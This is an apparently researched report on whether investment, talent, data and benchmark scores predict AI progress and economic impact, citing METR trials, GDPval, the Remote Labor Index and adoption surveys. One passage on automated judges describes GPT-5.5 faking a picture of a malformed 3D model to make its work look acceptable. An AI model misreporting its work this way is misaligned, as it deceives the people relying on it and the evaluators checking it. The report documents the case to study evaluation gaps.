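Companies' spending on AI reflects what they expect from it, so it can precede progress when managers have seen unreleased models or know their order books, but it lags when they are reacting to a model that everyone has seen or to their rivals' budgets. Quid's investment series has been a poor early sign. It fell from $360.7 billion in 2021, a boom year for startups of every kind, to $201 billion in 2023. OpenAI trained GPT-4 and released ChatGPT during those two years, so anyone relying on the series would have expected a slowdown just as the AI boom began.

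Private investment can also be a poor guide to how countries compare. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models trailed by only about seven months. These figures do exclude Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

### When the money came first

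In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The plan relied on machines with many processors running programs written as logical rules. The project prompted more spending abroad. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that they could lose their lead in computing. The US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. Britain budgeted £350 million for its own program.

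Japan spent more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. Its engineers built working parallel machines, one with 512 processors, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people wanted specialized ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free. Three governments had raised their spending partly in response to one another, so the increases were hardly independent evidence that machine reasoning was near.

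Investors were right that self-driving cars were coming, but they expected them too early. A Brookings Institution study by Cameron Kerry and Jack Karsten counted about $80 billion of investments and acquisitions between August 2014 and June 2017. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open a service without safety drivers to the public until October 2020, in Phoenix. By April 2025 it was providing 250,000 paid rides a week, about one for every thousand Uber trips worldwide. That was roughly eight years after the investments Brookings counted, and much of that money went to companies that never got that far. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

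Today's AI spending is based on better evidence than the Fifth Generation project or the investment in self-driving cars. Developers can use scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and model error, while the Fifth Generation's planners had nothing comparable. But scaling laws do not predict when customers will pay enough to cover a cloud company's costs, and investors in self-driving cars made a similar mistake about timing.

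### Counting researchers

Staff numbers are the simplest measure of talent. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 later that year, according to The Information. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had about 4,500 by March 2026 and aimed for around 8,000 by the end of the year. From February 2023 to March 2026, its staff slightly more than doubled each year on average.

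Many of the new jobs are in sales and customer support, so total headcount is a poor measure of research effort. Headcounts are also only roughly comparable between companies. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that many OpenAI employees do support work, while Google may not count people in equivalent jobs as AI staff.

In 2023, funding identified future AI leaders much better than headcount did. According to The Information, Anthropic had 300 employees late that year, the language-model company Cohere had 275 and the video company Synthesia had 300. But Anthropic had raised over $7 billion, 16 times as much as Cohere and about 45 times as much as Synthesia, and by November 2026 its model was at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Three companies are a tiny sample, but this fits the explanation that money bought the compute that small teams needed.

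Job advertisements give an earlier signal because they describe jobs a company has not yet filled. In one count, Epoch AI found 21 openings at OpenAI related to designing its own chips and none at Anthropic. Advertisements show what a company plans to do but not how many people already work on it, so the same number of openings could belong to a large, growing team or to one with no members yet.

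Researchers usually compare countries' AI talent by counting paper authors. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, looked at authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of each author's first degree as a proxy for origin. Among the top fifth of these researchers, the share working in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. This was a useful early sign of China's strength. Migration counts alone would have missed much of it, since they leave out people who never move. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the DeepSeek authors they traced had never studied or worked outside China.

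Author counts are a useful measure of talent only while good researchers publish. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training method and compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying its most commercially important papers by six months. A laboratory that publishes less might now be keeping an important discovery secret. Counts based on papers therefore increasingly reflect the work of universities and Chinese laboratories, along with the research that leading American companies are willing to share.

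### How much do researchers add to compute?

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to divide the credit between machines and people. They used Cobb and Douglas's production function:

progress = A × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

Here A is general research productivity rather than algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the US stock of computing power after depreciation, and researchers are people employed as computer scientists or systems analysts. Douglas and Verstyuk compared the formula with six measures of progress: AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, a language benchmark, an image-recognition benchmark, and their own index of 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

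If the number of researchers stays constant, doubling compute raises progress by about 15 percent (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), so progress doubles after five doublings of compute. Computing power doubled about every two years, which implies that progress doubles about every ten years. Papers and patents did double at about that rate over the long run.

The benchmarks doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk had assumed that AI's share of all computing power was constant, but they suspect it was growing. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Over the same period, the compute used to train leading models doubled about every six months. Dividing six months by 0.2 gives 2.5 years, close to the benchmarks' doubling time.

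On these exponents, 10 percent more researchers would raise progress by about 8 percent, and 10 percent more compute by only 2 percent. The importance of people is an assumption of the model, though Douglas and Verstyuk consider it the most underappreciated result. They did not estimate the exponents from AI progress, but took them from the 80 percent share of US research companies' value added that goes to employees, because in a competitive market each input's share of income should equal its elasticity.

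A frontier laboratory, by contrast, appears to spend far more on compute than on staff. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. If each of 4,500 employees cost $1 million a year, a generous figure chosen for illustration, staff would cost $4.5 billion and compute would make up 81 percent of the combined bill. The same method would then give compute an elasticity of about 0.8 and people about 0.2, reversing the conclusion.

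The formula's good fit is not conclusive, because both inputs and all six measures grew roughly exponentially, and almost any two steadily growing series will fit each other fairly well. Douglas and Verstyuk also report that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding in the 1970s and after 1987, do not stand out in their results. But their data before 2000 has only one point per decade and could hardly show a short dip, so this is not strong evidence that money matters little in the short run.

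*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. But the averages were fairly close together and individual answers varied widely, so the survey does not support the claim that compute explains nearly all AI progress.

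### The text that was supposed to run out

Forecasters have used data more to predict when AI progress would stop than to predict progress itself. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the amount of text people have published online with the amount used to train language models. In the 2024 revision, they estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of text each. At four bytes per token, that is a little over 400 trillion tokens, and a fuller simulation gave 510 trillion. They then counted only the 10 to 40 percent good enough for training and assumed that developers could train on each text several times.

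The largest training dataset held about 10 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would reach an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens in about four years. The table shows how far the forecast moved, using dates from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarizes the revised paper.

| Forecast | Usable text (tokens) | Fully used |
|---|---|---|
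| 2022 | About 10 trillion | 2024 |
| 2024, central | 300 trillion | 2028 (80% range: 2026–2032) |
| 2024, if models are overtrained 5-fold | 300 trillion | 2027 |
| 2024, if models are overtrained 100-fold | 300 trillion | 2025 |

"Overtraining" means training a small model on more text than is best for its training budget, so that it costs less to run. Overtraining factors are relative to training that makes the best use of the budget. Meta had already overtrained its Llama 3-70B model tenfold. The central date moved by four years because of two discoveries about how to use existing text. Carefully filtered web pages worked better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

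In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, OpenMined rejects Elon Musk's claim that AI had exhausted all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark about "peak data", pointing out that developers had built almost all of these models from the public web. The 45 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash are only 15 percent of the central estimate of the stock, and some may be repeats or machine-written. The leading American laboratories no longer disclose their totals, so it is still unclear whether the forecast for 2028 will hold.

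Progress could continue even if the text runs out on schedule. Epoch AI calculated that developers could enlarge the model while keeping the dataset fixed, and that this would be equivalent to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains leveled off.

### From tokens to tasks

Reasoning models improved quickly while people were announcing that training data was running out, because reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers rather than more web pages. Synthetic data, which a model writes to train itself or another model, also weakened the link between progress and the supply of human text. In 2024 Epoch AI thought that synthetic data reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where reasoning models then made some of their largest gains. A developer that generates its own training data is converting compute into data, so the two are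 no longer separate inputs.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about a newer product, the reinforcement-learning environment. This is a simulated workplace with tasks and a program that grades the results. For example, a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb's website. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a program like Slack costs about $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each.

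Tasks are much harder to add up than tokens. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. The people interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reached about 70 percent. A collection that was valuable for last year's model may be nearly worthless for this year's, so a count of tasks means little without knowing which model the tasks are for.

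Spending is easier to count. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in one training run, for a total of $480 in compute. If the developer reuses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400 on compute, so buying a bad task to save a few hundred dollars wastes more money than it saves. Mechanize sells such tasks and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic shows why data and compute are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

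The sellers' revenue gives a partial view of the market. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, at more than $1.4 billion. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from model developers. No single supplier's sales are a reliable guide to the total, because Meta has since absorbed most of Scale AI and laboratories are making more of their environments themselves. The work is also shifting toward reinforcement-learning environments, which Scale AI says were involved in nearly half of its new training-data projects.

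### What remains once compute is known

These inputs tend to grow together, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* found that some frontier companies at least doubled their staff every year while the capital they received tripled. Compute grew as well, so almost any of these series would appear to predict progress.

*GATE* argues that "few factors rival compute" in predictive power, once compute is adjusted for better software. Better software comes largely from researchers, and estimates of its contribution can also include the effects of better data, so the claim is compatible with talent and data mattering a great deal.

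Of the three, investment is the least useful for predicting what a given amount of compute will achieve, but it helps predict how much compute there will be. The four cloud companies' free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, 70 percent less than a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, although a slowdown in its search business was part of the reason. If investors refuse to finance further growth, the effect should appear in budgets a year or two before it appears in the largest training runs.

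Talent should add more information, since people invent the algorithms that get better results from the same compute. The available counts mostly fail to measure this contribution because they mix researchers with salespeople or cover only people who publish, and they treat everyone as equally productive. Private data on each laboratory's researchers and their experiments might be very informative, but outsiders don't have it.

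Of the three, data is the best candidate for an advance signal, because reasoning models broke the relationship between training compute and capability partly by using a different kind of data. Purchases of training environments would not have predicted the first one, OpenAI's o1, because the market took off only after o1 had shown that the method worked. But these purchases now show where laboratories are directing their effort, which compute totals cannot. The people Barber and Denain interviewed expected fast growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and less emphasis on mathematics. If they are right, models should improve at office software soon after laboratories buy those tasks, even in a year when total compute grows no faster than usual.

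## Do capability scores predict what AI can do at work?

Training a model on copies of office software should raise its scores on office tasks. The model may still be less useful in a real office than on those tasks, though forecasters who rely on capability scores assume it will be about as useful. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, would have predicted much bigger economic effects than followed if someone had told him in 2020 that models would get half of GPQA's graduate-level science questions right.

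### A trial with working developers

The most direct check is to time people at work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

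Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, as economists predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tests, so its scores did not predict a slowdown either.

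Sixteen people working on code they know very well are not typical of all programmers, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI might speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The first conclusion matters because much of the evidence about AI at work comes from asking workers. METR still runs surveys, which are cheap and can cover questions that experiments can't. In describing its latest survey, however, METR (2026) cautions that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

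METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to cut task time by 18 percent for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4 percent for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR (2026) calls these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger. *Assessing heterogeneity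 in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for these omissions and estimates a speedup of about 20 percent, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate.

The best models' time horizon grew about fivefold between the first trial and the end of 2025, so the trials and the scores at least moved in the same direction. The trials are too imprecise to show much more. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wants many more trials, including some that AI companies run on their own staff. METR's trouble recruiting participants suggests that companies should start such trials before their staff get used to the tools.

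### Why tests and work differ

Cotra describes benchmarks as "clean and contained" and the real world as "messy and open-ended". This is partly because benchmark developers prefer tasks that a program can score. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution to tasks in some of the projects they studied. But its code typically lacked documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A program that checked only whether the code ran correctly would have passed work that the project's maintainers would have sent back.

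Missing context is another cause. The developers in METR's trial said the AI didn't use the unwritten knowledge of their projects that they had built up over years. A benchmark has to put everything the model needs into the instructions. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions to an average of 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files.

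Long jobs also require reliability. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 54 percent of the time, unless it corrects its errors. People who can't tell in advance which results are wrong have to check them all. In METR's trial, developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.

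Finally, most jobs involve other people. Employees ask what a client wants, wait for a colleague to finish their part, or work around another department's software. Most benchmarks give one model one task and let it work undisturbed.

### Two tests built from real jobs

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are meant to close this gap by using real professional work and human judges. For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

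*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on past projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The freelancers sold the researchers the original brief, the files and the finished work for $41 on average. The agents therefore work on real commissions, but no client is waiting for the results or paying for them.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
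| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, architecture, video, audio, games, data analysis |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours (graded tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | Judges think a client would accept the AI's work and that it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
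| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later score | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent on GDPval and completed 1.7 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects. Since the same model took both tests, the large difference in scores comes from the tests. The kind of work seems to matter most. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, which suits language models, while many of the index's freelance projects require a model to operate design software and judge the result by eye or ear. In the index's first round, judges found that 46 percent of the agents' work was of poor quality, 36 percent was incomplete and 18 percent had corrupted files. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents' few successes were mainly in audio, images,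 writing and simple data graphics.

GDPval's tasks are also shorter, and models did best on those that take a person less than two hours. But length doesn't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because success there does not fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that a time horizon can't describe such varied work. Models still fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some jobs that take a professional hours.

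GDPval's standard is also looser. Two experts agreed on which piece of work was better only 71 percent of the time, and this disagreement pushes scores below 50 percent up toward 50. When new experts rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23 percent of their ratings favored GPT-5.

Even a high GDPval score can save surprisingly little time, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for an expert who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

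expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, making it 90 times as fast, but reviewing its work took 109 minutes. With a win rate of 39 percent, and the expert redoing the tasks it failed, the average total is 360 minutes, a saving of only 11 percent. GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of the time, would have made the expert slower, much as AI did in METR's first trial. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives GPT-5.2's win rate as 70.9 percent, which would make the expert about 1.7 times as fast if nothing else changed. Even a perfect model would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast unless reviewing also got quicker. This calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, and experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

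More recent GDPval results mostly don't compare models with people. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on GDPval-AA, a version that ranks models against one another using Elo ratings, as in chess. Because these ratings are relative, they can keep rising but don't show how many tasks a model does as well as a professional.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose slowly at first. The record was 4.2 percent until mid-2026, when the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, tested three newer models. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

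Some of the increase came from better equipment. By mid-2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its work as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project, while the median project had cost $200 when a person did it. But Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 had a few months earlier, and most of that gain probably came from improvements in the model.

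These results allow a rough check of whether a general capability score predicts success at realistic work. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The odds of completing a project were 15 times higher for GPT-6 Astra, so they doubled about every five points. At that rate, Fable 5.2, which scores five points above GPT-6 Astra, should have completed about 35 percent of the projects, fairly close to the 41.3 percent it did complete. This is encouraging for the view that general capability predicts success at work, but the comparison involves only three models and ignores the change in equipment after GPT-5. The prediction also relied on two earlier results from the same test, because the index alone could not have shown that a model at 150 would fail almost every project.

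### From single models to organizations

Even a model that completed every project would have been tested only on work that one freelancer can do alone. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that scores for single agents can mislead about economic effects, because the organizations that compete in markets combine many agents. They distinguish competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (how well an agent works with others).

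Their example is an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers the reverse, and coordinators 1 at both. A firm's competence depends on its members' average skills, and a weakness in either drags it down:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI model that scored 3 at both skills would beat every person on an individual test and still be less competent than the mixed firm.

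Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before adding people makes each of them less productive:

best firm size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best size for their firms is six people. The best size rises to about 16 at a score of 0.9 and 174 at 0.99, and there is no limit at 1. The coordinators, who score 0.97, come last on both skill tests, but hiring them raises the economy's total production from 165 to 182.

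Imas and colleagues use this to explain why AI has improved so much but changed the economy so little. They argue that models have become competent but still coordinate poorly. In studies they cite, teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 percent worse. By the same argument, benchmarks could miss a sudden change. If AI agents were already close to the threshold, a slight improvement in how they work together could make very large AI firms viable while scores for individual models hardly moved.

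The numbers in the example are invented, and Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are not forecasts. The distinction between competence and coordination is useful, but there is no coordination score for real models comparable to the scores for individual skill. The limits on coordination may already be loosening, since Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 can direct hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Some benchmark results also already reflect a little organization. For example, adding the critic improved the work on the Remote Labor Index, so that score measures a team of two.

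### A closing gap or a permanent blind spot?

The rapid rise on realistic tests suggests that the gap between capability scores and performance at work is mostly a time lag. An agent completed two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index 13 months after its release, though people had once cited it as proof that AI couldn't do real jobs. If the odds of completing a project keep doubling with every five points on the capability index, and that index keeps rising by 14 points a year, agents will complete more than 80 percent of the projects by late 2027.

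The other reading is that each new test leaves out work that is hard to grade, so a high score is weaker evidence of ability at work than it seems. To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped those that require physical labor, take a long time to evaluate, or are hard to judge in a web browser. That left 43, and the final set covers 23. They also excluded projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, and they warn that an agent could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people at such work. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

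Replacing human judges with AI would make the blind spot worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people had accepted only 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake a picture of it. Catching this required opening and inspecting the 3D file, a kind of computer work that AI models are still bad at. The automated judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

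A model's score can also differ greatly between versions of the same test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69 percent on the Artificial Analysis version of AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Anthropic reports a score of 41.4 percent for the same model on AutomationBench.

The delay reading seems right for the kinds of work that tests already cover, where scores have repeatedly risen quickly, but it is much less convincing for whole jobs. In the same month that Fable 5.2 set the record on the Remote Labor Index, it was one of the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI relays a colleague's comparison of GDPval's self-contained tasks to fixing bugs. AI took over much of the bug fixing without replacing software engineers, who now spend more time delegating and less writing code. Burnham expects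 that models good enough to saturate GDPval or the Remote Labor Index could change other office jobs in the same way.

Testing agents on the excluded work would help to decide between the two readings. If the gap is only a delay, today's best agents should already do fairly well on projects that involve questioning a client or sharing the work with a team. If tests keep leaving out the hard part, agents would at first score near zero on such projects, as they did on the Remote Labor Index in the same month that GDPval showed models close to matching professionals.

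## How long capability takes to show in the economy

Even if AI agents can do much of the work people are paid for, production and employment statistics may take years to change. Economists have studied such delays since the 1980s, mainly in the histories of electricity and computers. Flat productivity figures are therefore hard for forecasters to interpret, since they could mean either that AI isn't very useful or that firms haven't finished adapting to it.

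### Dynamos and computers

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet productivity had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than before. Economists called this the productivity paradox.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain this kind of delay. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the following decade, some 40 years after the first power stations opened.

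David traced much of the delay to the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power down to the machines, which had to stand close to the shafts. At first, owners simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this often required a new factory, and owners of working steam plants had little reason to scrap them.

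Computers followed a similar course. Coyle (2025) writes in *Measuring AI's economic impact* that digital technologies nearly doubled US productivity growth to 2.5 percent a year in the second half of the 1990s. She adds that the measured gains from steam and electricity were surprisingly modest even once they appeared in the statistics.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that part of the delay comes from how statisticians count investment. When employees spend time on investments that complement a new technology, such as retraining or rewriting procedures, national accounts count their hours as labor but mostly don't count the results as production.

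Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, 10 of them stop producing and reorganize the firm's work around a new tool. In the third year they return to production, and every worker produces 1.12 units. The last column of the table counts each worker's year of reorganizing as one unit of production.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganizing | Units made | Measured productivity | Productivity including reorganization |
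|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 112 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Measured productivity drops by 10 percent and then jumps by 24 percent in a single year, which gives the curve its J shape. In reality, productivity rose by 12 percent without ever falling. But even 12 percent overstates the gain, because the firm invested 20 units' worth of labor to get it. If the benefits of that investment wear off over five years, replacing it takes 4 units a year, and the true gain is 8 percent.

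Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the unmeasured investment that accompanied computers and software. When they included it, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level.

The J-curve explains why a useful technology might not raise measured productivity at first, but it can't show that a rise is coming. Measured productivity would dip in the same way if firms spent years reorganizing around a tool that turned out to be useless.

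### Does AI have to wait for organizations?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, as electricity's did, even if capability rises quickly. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products developers build with them, and both from diffusion, in which people and organizations adopt those products and change how they work. Methods can improve within months, but diffusion depends on how quickly people learn, firms restructure and laws change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

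The opposing view is that firms would need little reorganization to use a sufficiently capable AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that companies could take on a "drop-in remote worker" much as they take on a new employee. He thought such agents might arrive before firms had finished adapting to weaker models, in which case much of the economic effect could come in a sudden jump. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives a related reason to doubt that AI will follow the historical pattern. Chips and the internet made people more productive, so their effects were limited by people's time and attention. AI might remove that limit by replacing the people.

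Self-driving taxis are a partial test, since they replace a whole job and passengers hardly have to change their habits. Four and a half years after opening to the public, Waymo provided only one ride for every thousand Uber trips. Software agents should spread faster because they don't need cars or a separate permit for each city. But to replace a worker outright, an agent would have to learn a firm's unwritten knowledge and cooperate with colleagues, which tests of paid work mostly leave out. Until agents can do this, firms must adapt to them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account seems to describe 2026 better. It is a weaker guide to what would happen once agents could do whole jobs.

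### From 25 percent to 88 percent

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023, when 3.7 percent said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the figure had reached about 10 percent by late 2025. That November the bureau began asking about use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18 percent, a larger increase than over the previous two years.

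Adoption has kept rising under the new wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure as 25.0 percent, with 28.2 percent of businesses expecting to be using AI within six months. The current rate is 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

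Other surveys find much higher rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals and a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Gallup polls American employees, and McKinsey surveys managers around the world.

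| Survey | Date | What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Late 2026 | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Gallup | Third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Firms in four countries that use AI | 69% |
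| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | 2025 | Companies that regularly use AI in at least one function | 88% |

Much of the spread between surveys comes from whether they count firms or workers. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 workers, and together they employ 27 percent of the workforce. Fewer than 1 percent have 250 or more, and they employ 56 percent. If 20 percent of the small firms, 80 percent of the large ones and 40 percent of those in between used AI, 21 percent of all firms would use it, but those firms would employ 57 percent of the workforce.

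Counting workers explains only part of the difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own data by employment, which raises the rate only from 18 to 32 percent. The Atlanta Fed found 78 percent at about the same time. Allen suggests several other causes. Businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, which is what the bureau originally wanted to measure. About a tenth of them say they don't know whether they use AI. Senior executives probably know more, but they may also feel pressure to say their company uses it. McKinsey's respondents often work for large companies, and McKinsey counts a company if even one department uses AI.

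These rates don't measure how much people use AI. Allen cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey in which 8 percent of American workers used it daily. By the third quarter of 2026, Gallup's figure had doubled, but only to 16 percent. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

By a rough calculation, such use would have little effect on national statistics. If 53 percent of employees used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and it doubled their speed during that time, total production would rise by about 2 percent, or half a percentage point a year over the four years since ChatGPT came out. Hours of use will also become a worse measure as agents do more work unattended. The number of tokens firms buy would be a better one, but Allen notes that research on this has barely begun.

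### Productivity and profits

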